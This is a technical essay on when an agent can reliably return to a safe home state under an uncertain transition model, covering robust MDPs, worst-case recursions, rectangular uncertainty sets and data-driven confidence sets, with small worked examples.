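# Reversibility When the Transition Model Is Uncertain

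## What it means to be able to return when the model is unknown

In ordinary speech, an action is reversible if whoever took it can get back to where they were. Researchers in planning and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and observing what follows) use this idea to distinguish safe experiments from ruinous ones, since an agent that can always get back can risk trying something new. If the agent knows exactly how its surroundings respond to each action, it can look for a way back by routine calculation. But a robot on unfamiliar ground has at best a set of possible descriptions of that ground, and a route back that works under one may end in a ditch under another. Reversibility then needs a more careful definition, and two definitions that look almost alike can give completely different results.

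### States, actions and policies

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a square on a map together with the condition of the robot's wheels. It chooses an action, and chance determines the next state. The transition model $P$ gives the probability $P(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. Textbooks attach a reward to every transition and look for the behaviour that collects the most reward, but questions of return only require knowing whether the agent gets back.

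A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, lecture notes by Grand-Clément (2026), classifies policies by how much of the past they use. A history-dependent policy may use every state and action so far. A memoryless policy, which Grand-Clément calls "stationary", uses only the current state, so it treats the agent's fifth visit to a room like its first. Either kind may be deterministic, specifying one action, or randomised, specifying the probabilities with which the agent draws one.

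In a single known model, memory and randomness bring no advantage. Grand-Clément shows that some memoryless deterministic policy does as well as any other when later rewards count for less. Van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023) note in *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* that memoryless policies also suffice for reaching a target with probability one, and a search through the graph of states finds them. With several possible models, both memory and randomness become useful.

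### Learning where some mistakes are final

An agent that does not know the transition model has to learn it by acting, and the standard method is to favour whatever it has rarely tried. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the proofs behind this method assume ergodicity, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other, so the agent can recover from any mistake. Most physical machines are not ergodic and would break long before the agent had explored much. Moldovan and Abbeel's example is a robot helicopter, which cannot recover by itself from a crash.

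Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, find the same assumption in nearly all of learning theory. Some results assume that the agent is reset at intervals. Others require a "communicating" process, in which every state stays reachable. The assumption is less visible when it enters through regret, the reward a learner gave up relative to a reference policy. If theorists compare the two only on the states the learner visited, a car that has hit a wall adds no regret by sitting there, because no policy could do better from that state. Plaut and colleagues reduce the difficulty to a problem with two actions, "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. No learning algorithm can guarantee a good result in this problem without some further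 source of information.

In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) measured how badly learners fare in simulation when some failures are permanent. Their tasks include motors that burn out and objects that fall off tables, and each has a setting that makes recovery harder. When nobody reset a robot arm during training to move objects about a table, the share of test runs that ended in an irrecoverable state rose from 0.10 to 0.95 as the targets moved nearer the edge. With resets, the share stayed at zero. Targets near the edge might simply make the task harder, so they also built a version in which a shelf within the arm's reach catches whatever falls. Objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended in an irrecoverable state.

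The trend follows from compounding risk. If every step carries a risk of at least $\varepsilon$ of permanent failure, the agent has probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^t$ of avoiding it for $t$ steps. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this bound is about 37 per cent after 1,000 steps and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000.

In another of their tasks, a small vehicle must pass a region that pulls it in. An unprotected learner got stuck in 93 per cent of runs at the largest hazard size. An override that used the simulator to check which states were recoverable reduced this to zero at every hazard size, although at the two largest sizes the vehicle never reached its goal either. A robot in the field has no accurate simulator to check, so it has to use its uncertain model to judge which states are recoverable.

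### Return in one model and in many

Let $H$ be the home set, the state or states to which the agent must be able to get back. Write $R_s(\pi,P)$ for the probability that an agent starting in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ reaches $H$ sooner or later when $P$ governs the transitions. (Reinforcement learning papers also use "return" for accumulated reward, which is a different thing.) In a known model the agent's best prospect is

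$$\sup_{\pi} R_s(\pi,P),$$

where "sup" means the highest value that policies attain or approach. A policy that the agent uses for getting home is a return policy. If some return policy attains one, the agent has almost-sure return: it gets home with probability one, with no limit on the time taken. A latch that gives way on one push in ten is good enough, because the agent can go on pushing. A state from which home is out of reach under the true model is a trap.

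Now suppose the agent knows only that the true model lies in a plausible set $C$, made up of the models that prior knowledge and data have not ruled out. The formula needs a second operation, "inf", the worst value over the models in $C$, and there are two places to put it:

$$G(s)=\sup_{\pi}\,\inf_{P\in C}R_s(\pi,P),\qquad I(s)=\inf_{P\in C}\,\sup_{\pi}R_s(\pi,P).$$

To compute the guaranteed return probability, $G$, we find each policy's lowest return probability across the models, then take the highest of these values. To compute the informed return probability, $I$, we find the highest return probability that any policy achieves in each model, then take the lowest of these values. An agent could count on $I$ if it knew the model before it moved.

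$G$ never exceeds $I$. Pick any policy $\pi_0$ and any model $P_0$ in $C$. Then

$$\inf_{P\in C}R_s(\pi_0,P)\;\le\;R_s(\pi_0,P_0)\;\le\;\sup_{\pi}R_s(\pi,P_0).$$

The left end does not depend on $P_0$, and the right end does not depend on $\pi_0$. The inequality therefore still holds when $\pi_0$ is the policy that maximizes the left end and $P_0$ is the model that minimizes the right end. The left end is then $G$ and the right end is $I$.

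An agent that does not know the model has to use $G$, because its policy can depend only on what it has seen, and it has not seen which model is true. $I$ relies on a return policy for each model, and the agent cannot tell which one to follow. We therefore distinguish two kinds of reversibility. A state is robustly reversible if one return policy reaches home with probability one in every model of the plausible set. It is reversible model by model if every plausible model has some such policy, possibly a different one for each.

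Grand-Clément describes the order of operations in $G$ as a game against an opponent known in the literature as nature. The agent commits to a policy, and then nature, knowing the policy, picks the model once, before anything happens. Nature knows the probabilities with which the agent randomises, but not the outcomes. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024), on robust planning for agents that cannot see the full state, gives an example in which the best achievable value depends on whether the agent or nature moves first.

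### A room with two doors

From home the agent can enter a room with a left door and a right door. In model 1 the left door leads home and the right door leads to a trap. In model 2 the destinations are swapped. The plausible set contains only these two models.

The room is reversible model by model, since "take the left door" always works in model 1 and "take the right door" always works in model 2, so $I=1$. But a policy that takes the left door with probability $x$ gets home with probability $x$ in model 1 and $1-x$ in model 2. The smaller of these is largest at $x=1/2$, so $G=1/2$. Memory cannot help because the agent chooses only once. Moldovan and Abbeel use a figure with this structure to show that it is not enough for a return policy to exist in each model. Their agent is sure that there is a way back, but going in is still unsafe because it does not know which way that is.

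Tossing a coin gives the agent a guarantee above zero, whereas any deterministic policy has a guarantee of zero. This holds only if nature must arrange the doors before the agent grasps a handle. If nature could arrange them after seeing which handle the agent had grasped, the guarantee would be zero for every policy.

The gap between $G$ and $I$ can also close because $I$ falls, without improving $G$. Suppose the plausible set also includes every model in which the left door leads home with some probability $p$ and the right door with probability $1-p$. Knowing the model does not help when $p=1/2$, so $I$ drops from 1 to 1/2 while $G$ does not change. Grand-Clément proves an equality of this kind for discounted reward when the set is closed, contains all mixtures of its members, and is rectangular, meaning that the transitions out of each state vary independently of those out of the others.

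Two small changes make the room robustly reversible. In the *second-try* room, the wrong door leads round into the same room again. In the *look* room, the wrong door is once more fatal, but a third action, "look", takes the agent to a side state and from there back to the room. There are two possible side states, one for each model, so a visit reveals which model is true. The guaranteed return probability depends on the kind of policy the agent may use:

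| Room | Memoryless, deterministic | Memoryless, randomised | Any policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Second-try | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Look | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

In the second-try room, an agent that tosses a fair coin at every visit is still inside after $n$ attempts with probability $2^{-n}$, whichever model is true. An agent that remembers its last choice and switches doors needs at most two attempts. Both policies return almost surely, but only switching bounds the number of attempts. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, make a similar distinction for actions with several possible outcomes: a recovery plan without loops has a finite worst-case cost, while a plan with loops may be certain to succeed eventually but have an unbounded cost.

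The agent needs memory to benefit from the look room. Suppose a memoryless policy takes the left door with probability $x$, takes the right door with probability $z$, and looks otherwise. Unless it looks for ever, the agent leaves by the left door with probability $x/(x+z)$, whatever it saw, so the best guarantee remains 1/2. If the agent remembers one bit, which side state it visited, the guarantee rises to 1. This is still one policy in the sense that $G$ requires, since the rule is the same in both models and the agent acts differently only because of what it has seen.

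Van der Vegt and colleagues give an example with three environments. The agent can ask two questions, whose answers depend on the environment, and it reaches the target only if it then names the correct environment. It has to remember which environments are still possible, and this set can only shrink. When certainty is out of reach, the agent may need even more memory. Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, show that with just two environments, some infinite-memory strategies do better in both than any finite-memory strategy.

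Robust reversibility also requires the look to be conclusive. Suppose looking takes the agent to the correct side state only nine times in ten. The agent can make its chance of error as small as it likes by looking many times and going with the majority, so $G$ is still 1. But any finite sequence of results could have come from either model, so no policy attains 1 and the room is not robustly reversible.

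### From states to actions

When the model is known, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, grade an action by the highest probability, over all policies, of returning to the state in which the agent took it. The action is reversible if that probability is one and irreversible if it is zero. With a home set, the agent instead has to be able to reach any one of the states in that set. For example, a robot that rolls into the next room need not restore the exact state it left, as long as it can still reach its charging dock.

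Given a set of plausible models, an action is reversible if every outcome that has a nonzero probability in at least one of them is a reversible state. Entering the original two-door room is not reversible, because its only outcome is the room, which is not a reversible state.

The outcome of an action may itself give the agent information about the model. Suppose that on entering, the agent would see red walls under model 1 and blue walls under model 2. Entering would then be reversible without any further observation, because the agent could use the colour to choose the right door. Strictly, reversibility requires a return policy for each outcome that works in the models still plausible after the agent has seen that outcome.

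Canonaco and colleagues also require every outcome to have a way back. In their running example, a shopping agent places an order, which has two possible outcomes. If the goods have not shipped, the agent can cancel and rebuild its cart at a cost of 3. If they have shipped, it must send them back at a cost of at least 12, and this higher cost is the one that counts. Their "weak" reversal requires only that some possible course of events lead back from each outcome, whereas "strong" reversal requires a policy that guarantees it and is therefore similar to almost-sure return. Canonaco and colleagues also ask whether one reverse policy works for every state in which the action is available or each state needs its own. Needing a separate policy for each state is a much milder problem than needing one for each model, because the agent can see which state it started from.

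### Worst cases, averages and thresholds

A plausible set contains the possible models but doesn't specify how likely each one is. An agent that also has a belief, a probability distribution over transition models, can instead require that a single return policy get it home with at least a chosen probability, averaged over the belief. Moldovan and Abbeel used this requirement in 2012.

Suppose the agent in the original room gives model 1 a probability of 0.99. "Take the left door" then has an average return probability of 0.99, so an agent that requires an average of at least 0.95 goes in. If it requires 0.95 in the worst case, it stays out, because the best return probability it can guarantee is still 1/2. Which decision is better depends on how much the 0.99 can be trusted. The average is only as reliable as the belief used to compute it, while the worst-case standard can rule out a whole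 region because of one far-fetched model in the set. The two standards agree when the agent requires a return probability of one, provided the plausible set is finite and the belief gives every model in it some weight, because the average can then equal one only if the return probability is one in every model.

Averaging return probabilities is different from averaging the models, and Moldovan and Abbeel warn against confusing the two. If the two models of the second-try room are equally likely, the policy "always left" has an average return probability of 1/2, because it gets home in model 1 and circles forever in model 2. But in the averaged model, every attempt at the left door succeeds with probability 1/2, so the same policy appears certain to get home eventually.

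Calling individual states and actions reversible can also be misleading when the required probability of return is below one. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) counts a state and action in a random environment as reversible if they lead to a reversible state with at least a chosen probability. That is reasonable for a single excursion, but the risk accumulates over repeated ones. If each trip leaves a 90 per cent chance of a way back, the chance of still having one after 22 trips is less than 10 per cent. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which two policies begin with the same action in the same state, yet one meets a threshold of 0.8 and the other is certain to end in a trap. So only a whole policy can be called safe or unsafe, not the shared action. This difficulty disappears at probability one, because an agent that takes only reversible actions can always return with certainty, however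 many it takes.

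## Worst-case return over a fixed set of models, from 2005

Computing the guaranteed return probability $G$ directly from its definition would require checking every policy against every plausible model, and there are usually infinitely many of both. In 2005 two papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, replaced this search with a calculation that works backwards one step at a time, provided the plausible set has a particular shape. A robust MDP is an MDP with a set of transition models instead of a single one.

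Grand-Clément traces the idea of planning for the worst model to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, credit Givan and colleagues (2000) with describing the uncertainty by a lower and an upper bound on each probability. In a case study of about 32 million adults, Song and Marrero looked for lists of blood-pressure treatments from which doctor and patient could choose freely without losing more than 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years. When they planned for every plausible forecast of blood pressure and cholesterol, they could certify such a choice for 93.6 per cent of these adults. When they ignored the uncertainty in the forecasts, their lists met the limit for only 0.2 per cent.

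### The recursion

The standard theory maximises discounted reward, in which a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma<1$. This mixes the probability of return with the time it takes. With $\gamma=0.99$, a certain return that takes 50 steps scores about 0.605, the same as an immediate return that succeeds 60.5 per cent of the time. So we drop the discount, let the agent stop at home, and give it a reward of 1 on arrival and no other reward. The total reward is then 1 if the agent gets home and 0 if it does not, so its expected value is the return probability $R_s(\pi,P)$.

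Write $C(s,a)$ for the set of next-state distributions that the plausible models allow after action $a$ in state $s$, and assume that this set is closed, so that it contains its own worst case. Let $v_0$ be 1 at home and 0 everywhere else. Keep the value at home fixed at 1, and for every other state compute

$$v_{k+1}(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{p\in C(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v_k(s').$$

In each round, we find the allowed distribution that gives the lowest average of $v_k$ for each action, then choose the action with the highest such average. $v_k(s)$ is the probability of getting home within $k$ steps that the agent can guarantee when the distribution can be any member of $C(s,a)$ and can change at every step. The values never fall from one round to the next, and they approach a limit $v$.

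The minimum is easy to find when $C(s,a)$ consists of intervals. Every next state first gets its lower bound, and the remaining probability then goes to the next states with the lowest $v_k$ first, each up to its upper bound. Treating nature as a player who picks from a list of extreme distributions takes much more work, because the list can grow exponentially, as it does in a family of examples from *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026). With 21 next states, each with a probability between 1/22 and 3/22, the list has about 3.9 million entries.

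With a discount $\gamma<1$, the corresponding equation has exactly one solution, and each round multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$. Without the discount, there may be many solutions. If the only action in some state leaves the agent where it is, the equation for that state reduces to $v(s)=v(s)$, which any number satisfies, although the return probability is zero. The right solution is the smallest one, so the calculation starts from zero. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, point out that this kind of iteration gives only lower bounds in an ordinary MDP, and the same is true here. Stopping early therefore underestimates the return probability, which is the safe direction of error for certifying return.

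*IntervalMDP.jl* (2024), a software package for models with interval probabilities, uses this iteration to compute what its documentation calls the "pessimistic" probability of reaching a target. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026) gives a method for computing the exact value, previously an open problem. When there are too many states to sweep through, a planner can look ahead from only the current state. Massas and Indelman (2026), in *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, build a tree of sampled futures and obtain a lower bound by assigning the lowest possible reward to every unsampled outcome. For return, this would mean counting each unsampled outcome as a failure to get home.

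### One attempt with three outcomes

Suppose a robot stands on a slope below its home, and its only action is to try to drive up. The attempt succeeds with probability $h$, which is between 0.6 and 0.9. The robot tips into a ditch, which is a trap, with probability $t$ between 0 and 0.01. Otherwise it stays where it is.

The ditch has value 0 and home has value 1, so nature gives home as little as it can (0.6), the ditch as much as it can (0.01), and leaves the remaining 0.39 for the slope. The recursion becomes

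$$v_{k+1}=0.6+0.39\,v_k,$$

which gives 0.6, 0.834, 0.925 and 0.961 in the first four rounds. In the limit $v=0.6+0.39v$, so

$$v=\frac{0.6}{0.61}\approx 0.984.$$

We can check this without the recursion. A robot that keeps trying eventually leaves the slope, and when it does, it goes home with probability $h/(h+t)$. This ratio is lowest when $h=0.6$ and $t=0.01$.

The robot's probability of return is therefore at least about 98.4 per cent, but the slope is not robustly reversible, because return is uncertain in every model with $t$ above zero. If the chance of tipping over is at most one in a million per attempt, the guaranteed probability rises to about 0.999998, but return is still not almost sure.

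If the ditch is filled in, the equation becomes $v=0.6+0.4v$, whose solution is 1, so return is almost sure in every model. The probability that the robot is still on the slope after ten attempts is at most $0.4^{10}$, or about 1 in 9,500. Return would be almost sure with any positive lower bound on success, though a bound of 0.05 would make it slower. If the bound were zero, nature could block every attempt, and the guarantee would drop from 1 to 0.

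### Certain return depends only on supports

In this example, the changes that did not affect whether return was certain also left the support of the attempt (the set of next states with positive probability) unchanged. With finitely many states, changes that preserve the support never affect whether return is certain. Consider a memoryless return policy in a single model. If there is a path home from every state the policy can visit, then for some number of steps $n$ and some $\delta>0$, the agent gets home from any of these states within $n$ steps with probability at least $\delta$. The probability that it is still away after $mn$ steps is at most $(1-\delta)^m$, which goes to zero as $m$ grows. If the policy can visit a state with no path home, return is not certain. Changing the probabilities without moving any of them to or from zero changes only $\delta$.

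So when all the plausible models have the same supports, a memoryless policy that returns with certainty in one model does so in all of them, and the two kinds of reversibility from the previous section coincide. They differ in the two-door room only because where each door can lead depends on the model.

When the supports differ, we need an action that works for all of them. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) solve this problem in polynomial time in *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs*. Their algorithm repeatedly discards states from which the agent cannot force its way towards the target. It uses an outer set $X$ of states that may still be reversible and an inner set $Y$ of states from which the agent can make progress towards home.

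1. Put every state in $X$.
2. Put only the home states in $Y$. Then add every state of $X$ that has a suitable action: under every plausible support, all outcomes lie in $X$ and at least one lies in $Y$. Repeat until $Y$ stops growing.
3. If $Y$ is smaller than $X$, replace $X$ by $Y$ and go back to step 2. If they are equal, stop.

With $\mathcal U(s,a)$ for the supports that the plausible models allow after action $a$ in state $s$, this is

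$$\nu X.\;\mu Y.\;\; H\cup\{\,s:\exists a\;\;\forall U\in\mathcal U(s,a)\;\;\; U\subseteq X\ \text{and}\ U\cap Y\neq\varnothing\,\}.$$

The symbol $\nu$ is the greatest fixed point, which we reach by starting with all states and removing some. The symbol $\mu$ is the least fixed point, which we reach by starting with the empty set and adding states. The inner set has to grow outwards from home. Otherwise, two states that lead only to each other could both count as reversible, each because the other does.

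This example of the algorithm restores the ditch and adds a ledge. From the ledge the robot can walk to the slope, or it can climb, which gets it home with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2 and otherwise leaves it on the ledge. In the first pass, the slope joins $Y$ because every attempt there can reach home, and the ledge joins too. The ditch does not, so it drops out of $X$. In the second pass, the slope does not join $Y$, because in some models the attempt can lead to the ditch, which is now outside $X$. The ledge joins again because the robot can climb. The third pass changes nothing, and the algorithm stops with home and the ledge.

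The ledge is robustly reversible and the slope is not, even though a climb may succeed only one time in twenty and the robot gets home from the slope at least 98.4 per cent of the time. Using almost-sure return as a standard of safety means accepting rankings like this one.

Asadi and colleagues avoid listing the supports one by one by assuming a subroutine that checks whether, in a given state, some action reaches a given set with a probability above zero, whichever distribution nature picks. They show how to do this check efficiently for the usual kinds of plausible set. Growing the inner set requires at most a number of checks proportional to the square of the number of states. They also prove that if the agent can guarantee return probabilities as close to one as it likes, some policy guarantees return with probability one. This result fails in the room with the unreliable look, which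 lies outside their setting because its plausible set is not rectangular.

### What rectangular sets make possible

The recursion lets nature make a separate choice for each state and action. This is valid only if every combination of those choices is a plausible model. A set of models with this property is called rectangular. Separate intervals for each state and action give a rectangular set. The set is not rectangular if one unknown friction coefficient determines how the robot moves on every surface, because a coefficient that makes the ice slippery may make the gravel slippery too. The previous section's definition is weaker because it requires only that transitions out of different states be independent. We call it statewise rectangularity.

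When the set of models is rectangular, the order of $\sup$ and $\inf$ makes no difference, and $G$ and $I$ both equal the limit $v$ of the recursion. The proof has three steps.

1. The agent can guarantee a return probability of at least $v_k$ for every $k$, even against a nature that picks a new distribution at each step. A fixed model is a special case of this, so $G\ge v$.
2. For every state and action, choose the distribution in $C(s,a)$ with the lowest average of $v$. Because the set is rectangular, these choices together form a plausible model $P^*$. Whatever the agent does in state $s$ under $P^*$, the average of $v$ after the next step is at most $v(s)$.
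3. So under $P^*$ the expected value of $v$ never rises, whatever the policy. Since $v$ is 1 at home, the probability of being home at any later time cannot exceed $v(s)$. An agent that knew the model was $P^*$ could do no better than this, so $I\le v$.

Since $G\le I$ always holds, all three are equal. With the result of Asadi and colleagues, this implies that in a closed rectangular set a state that is reversible model by model is also robustly reversible. Grand-Clément explains the corresponding result for discounted reward by noting that nature can choose the worst transitions for each action separately, so it need not adapt to the policy. For the same reason, a memoryless deterministic policy is optimal there, whereas under statewise rectangularity the agent may have to randomise.

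Without rectangularity, even evaluating a single given policy can be very hard. Grand-Clément presents a proof that concerns return. A traveller with no choices to make moves between $n$ places along the roads of a map. The plausible set contains every way of assigning probabilities to the roads such that those leading out of each place sum to one, as do those leading into each place. Nature chooses the probabilities to delay the traveller's return to the starting place. The average delay cannot exceed $n$ steps, and under discounting nature does best if the return takes exactly $n$ steps every time. That is possible only if the map has a round trip that visits every place once. Computing nature's best result would therefore settle whether such a trip exists, which is the Hamiltonian cycle problem and has no known fast method. The condition on incoming roads causes the difficulty because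 it links the transitions out of different places.

Even a cleverer recursion cannot always be trusted on sets of other shapes. Grand-Clément shows that a recursion gives the right answer for every reward, starting point and discount factor only if the set is statewise rectangular once all mixtures of its members have been added. A recursion can still give the right answer for a particular problem on another set, and return is only one choice of reward.

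### What they cost

If a plausible set is not rectangular, we can replace it with its rectangular extension, the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The extension is easy to plan with, but it includes models outside the original set.

In the original two-door room, the agent knows that exactly one door leads home, but not which one. The rectangular extension lets each door lead home or to a trap independently of the other. It therefore has four models, including one in which both doors lead home and one in which both are traps. The guaranteed return probability falls from 1/2 to 0 because both doors may be traps.

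The guarantee falls further in the look room, where it was 1. In the extension, the two doors and the result of looking vary independently, which makes eight models. Both doors are traps in two of them, so the guarantee is again 0. Looking is useless even in the other six, because what the agent sees no longer depends on the doors. The guarantee also drops from 1 to 0 in the second-try room, where the wrong door only leads back into the room, because the extension includes a model in which both doors lead back.

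These errors all go in the same direction because, as Massas and Indelman note, enlarging the set can only lower the worst-case value. If the agent can certify return under the rectangular extension, the certificate also holds for the original set. If it cannot, the cause may be a real danger or a model that the enlargement added, and the calculation does not distinguish the two.

### A fixed model or a changing one

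So far, nature has picked one model and kept it fixed. This suits a robot with a bent axle, where the fault stays constant, better than a boat in gusty wind. Grand-Clément also considers the case where nature may change the model at every step, and separates it by what nature observes before choosing. If nature observes the agent's state and action, only the sets $C(s,a)$ matter, and every plausible set is equivalent to its rectangular extension. If it observes the state but must choose before the agent acts, the relevant set is the statewise extension.

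The guaranteed return probabilities in the three rooms are as follows.

| Room | Nature picks one of the two models and keeps it | Nature picks one of the two at each visit, before the agent acts | Rectangular extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Second-try | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Look | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

When nature can switch models between visits, looking tells the agent only how the doors were arranged when it looked. Grand-Clément concludes that, in general, an agent in this position gains nothing from learning, so a memoryless policy is as good as any. In the second-try room, the agent can still get home with certainty, but it has to toss a coin to choose a door at each visit. Switching doors after a failure now has a guarantee of zero, because nature can choose the model in response to the policy and always make the next door the wrong one.

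The last column applies whether or not the model can change. The worst model $P^*$ from the proof above is a single fixed model that limits the agent to $v$, so letting the model switch within a rectangular set does not make the worst case any worse. An agent that plans with a rectangular set is therefore already prepared for someone to rearrange the doors after it has reached for a handle. If the doors never move, this caution is unnecessary, and the agent would do better to keep the original set and learn which model is true. Algorithms for sets of a few whole environments do this.

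For return with probability one, the difference between fixed and changing models can also depend on whether an interval includes its endpoint. In the slope example without the ditch, suppose we know only that each attempt succeeds with some probability above zero, so the set of models is not closed. The robot gets home with certainty in every fixed model. But a changing nature can make successive attempts succeed with probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, and then the robot stays on the slope forever with a probability of about 0.58. Any fixed positive lower bound on the success probability rules this out.

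### Traps that nobody has seen

An undiscovered trap is a transition that may or may not exist, so its interval has a lower bound of zero and an upper bound above zero, like the ditch's. Bahmani and colleagues call a set of interval models "stable" if it has no such transition. Every transition is then either possible in all the models or impossible in all of them. Because the models have the same supports, an ordinary search of any one of them is enough to decide almost-sure return for the whole set. In an "unstable" set, nature can remove transitions, so the problem becomes a game against nature.

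Bahmani and colleagues concentrate on stable sets, which speeds up the calculation considerably. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), which presents a general-purpose solver, likewise relies on a "Constant-Support" assumption and leaves its removal to future work. But to make the slope stable, we have to decide beforehand whether the robot can fall into the ditch. Return is certain if we set the probability of a fall to zero, but not if we set it between 0.001 and 0.01. The planner only computes the consequences of that decision.

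This can be reasonable when the possible transitions are known independently. Bahmani and colleagues cite work by Badings and colleagues that obtains stable intervals for systems with known linear dynamics and noise whose distribution is unknown. Nazeri and colleagues assumed only a limit on how sharply the unknown dynamics can vary, and some of their intervals included zero.

The assumption is harder to notice when it enters through a measure of distance. A common way to build a plausible set is to include every model close enough to an estimate $\hat p$, and one common measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

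$$\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')}.$$

This is infinite if $p$ gives any probability to a next state to which $\hat p$ gives none. So if the robot has never tipped over, and $\hat p$ consists of observed frequencies, every model in the set gives tipping over zero probability, however large we make the set. The planner will then certify the slope because the robot hasn't tipped over yet, even though it could.

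Total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, has the opposite effect. Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty*, allow every distribution within a distance $\rho$ of the estimate, and assume a "fail-state" that the agent cannot leave in any model. The worst-case model can then move a probability of $\rho$ to the fail-state after any action, even if no such transition has ever been observed. If the estimated model contains a ten-step route home that never fails, then with $\rho=0.01$ the guaranteed return probability is $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.904, and the graph algorithm certifies no state except home.

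Under the first measure, the agent can overlook a trap it has not yet met, but under the second it must allow for one at every step. To certify return with probability one from anywhere outside home, the agent must know that some transitions are impossible, and it cannot establish that from uneventful attempts alone, however many it makes.

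## How data shrink the set of plausible models

Each time an agent acts, it observes another outcome, and some previously plausible models no longer fit its record. Learning theorists have a standard method for turning this record into a set of plausible models. They developed it for agents that seek reward, and an agent that wants to certify that it can return to an earlier state needs an extra assumption to use it.

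### Counts and a radius

Suppose the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$ on $n$ occasions, which we call visits. Let $\hat p(s')$ be the fraction of these visits that led to $s'$. The L1 distance measures how far the true distribution $p$ lies from this empirical one:

$$\lVert p-\hat p\rVert_1=\sum_{s'}|p(s')-\hat p(s')|.$$

This is twice the total variation distance and never exceeds 2. If there are $m$ possible next states, a large distance is unlikely:

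$$\Pr\big(\lVert p-\hat p\rVert_1\ge d\big)\;\le\;(2^m-2)\,e^{-nd^2/2}.$$

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, take this inequality from work by Weissman and colleagues. Setting the right-hand side equal to a chosen error probability $\delta$ and solving for $d$ gives a radius:

$$d(n)=\sqrt{\frac{2\,[\ln(2^m-2)+\ln(1/\delta)]}{n}}.$$

The confidence set for this state and action consists of all distributions within $d(n)$ of $\hat p$, and it contains the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$. Halving the radius $d(n)$ takes four times as many visits. With ten possible next states and $\delta=0.01$, the radius is about 0.48 after 100 visits and 0.15 after 1,000. Until the sixth visit, the radius exceeds 2, so the set contains every possible distribution.

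The construction grew out of interval estimation, a strategy for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The player computes a confidence interval for each machine's average payout and plays the machine whose interval has the highest upper bound. Strehl and Littman (2005) gave the first theoretical analysis of a version for MDPs in *A Theoretical Analysis of Model-Based Interval Estimation*. Their fuller treatment, *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008), proved that the agent acts nearly optimally, judged from whatever state it has reached, on all but a limited number of steps.

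Jaksch and colleagues used the same kind of set in their UCRL2 algorithm. Their bound on its regret is proportional to the "diameter" of the environment, which is the longest expected travel time between two states when the agent takes the quickest route. A single trap makes the diameter infinite, so the bound no longer limits the regret. The sets do not require a finite diameter and are still used. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) builds them from the same inequality for a learner that infers its rewards from human comparisons.

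All these learners are optimistic and plan for the most rewarding model in the set. To guarantee return, the agent plans for the worst model instead. Strehl and Littman give a quick procedure for finding the best distribution in an L1 set. The reverse procedure finds the worst distribution by moving $d/2$ of probability to the next state with the lowest value, taking it from the next states with the highest values first. Each state-action pair has its own set, so the whole plausible set is rectangular and the recursion from the previous section applies.

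Suppose the robot on the slope got home in three quarters of its attempts, stayed on the slope in the rest, and never tipped into the ditch. With three outcomes and $\delta=0.01$, the worst distribution after 100 attempts moves about 0.18 of probability from home to the ditch, and the guaranteed return probability is 0.76. If the proportions stay the same, the guarantee rises to 0.976 after 10,000 attempts and 0.998 after a million.

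### Keeping certificates valid

If the plausible set only shrinks, every state certified as robustly reversible stays certified. Let $C'$ be a subset of $C$, and let $s$ be robustly reversible under $C$. Then some policy $\pi$ has $R_s(\pi,P)=1$ for every $P$ in $C$. Every model in $C'$ is also in $C$, so the same $\pi$ returns with probability one in every model in $C'$, and $s$ is robustly reversible under $C'$.

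When data shrink the set of plausible models, the set of robustly reversible states can only stay the same or grow, and the agent can keep the return policies it already has. The guaranteed return probability $G$ cannot fall, because only adding models can lower it. Reversible actions also stay reversible, because removing models allows no new outcomes, and outcomes that were reversible states remain reversible.

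L1 sets do not shrink in this way on their own. The centre $\hat p$ moves with every visit, so a later set can contain models that an earlier one excluded. Suppose an attempt can only succeed or fail, and again $\delta=0.01$. After 80 successes in 100 visits, the set contains success probabilities from 0.637 to 0.963. If only 30 of the next 50 attempts succeed, the new set runs from 0.600 to 0.866. It is narrower than the old set but includes values between 0.600 and 0.637, which the old set excluded.

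The radius can also grow. UCRL2 uses

$$\sqrt{\frac{14\,m\,\ln(2At/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions and $t$ is the number of steps the agent has taken in total. If there are four actions and the agent does not repeat one of them between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the radius for that action grows by about 23 per cent, although the agent has learned nothing new about it.

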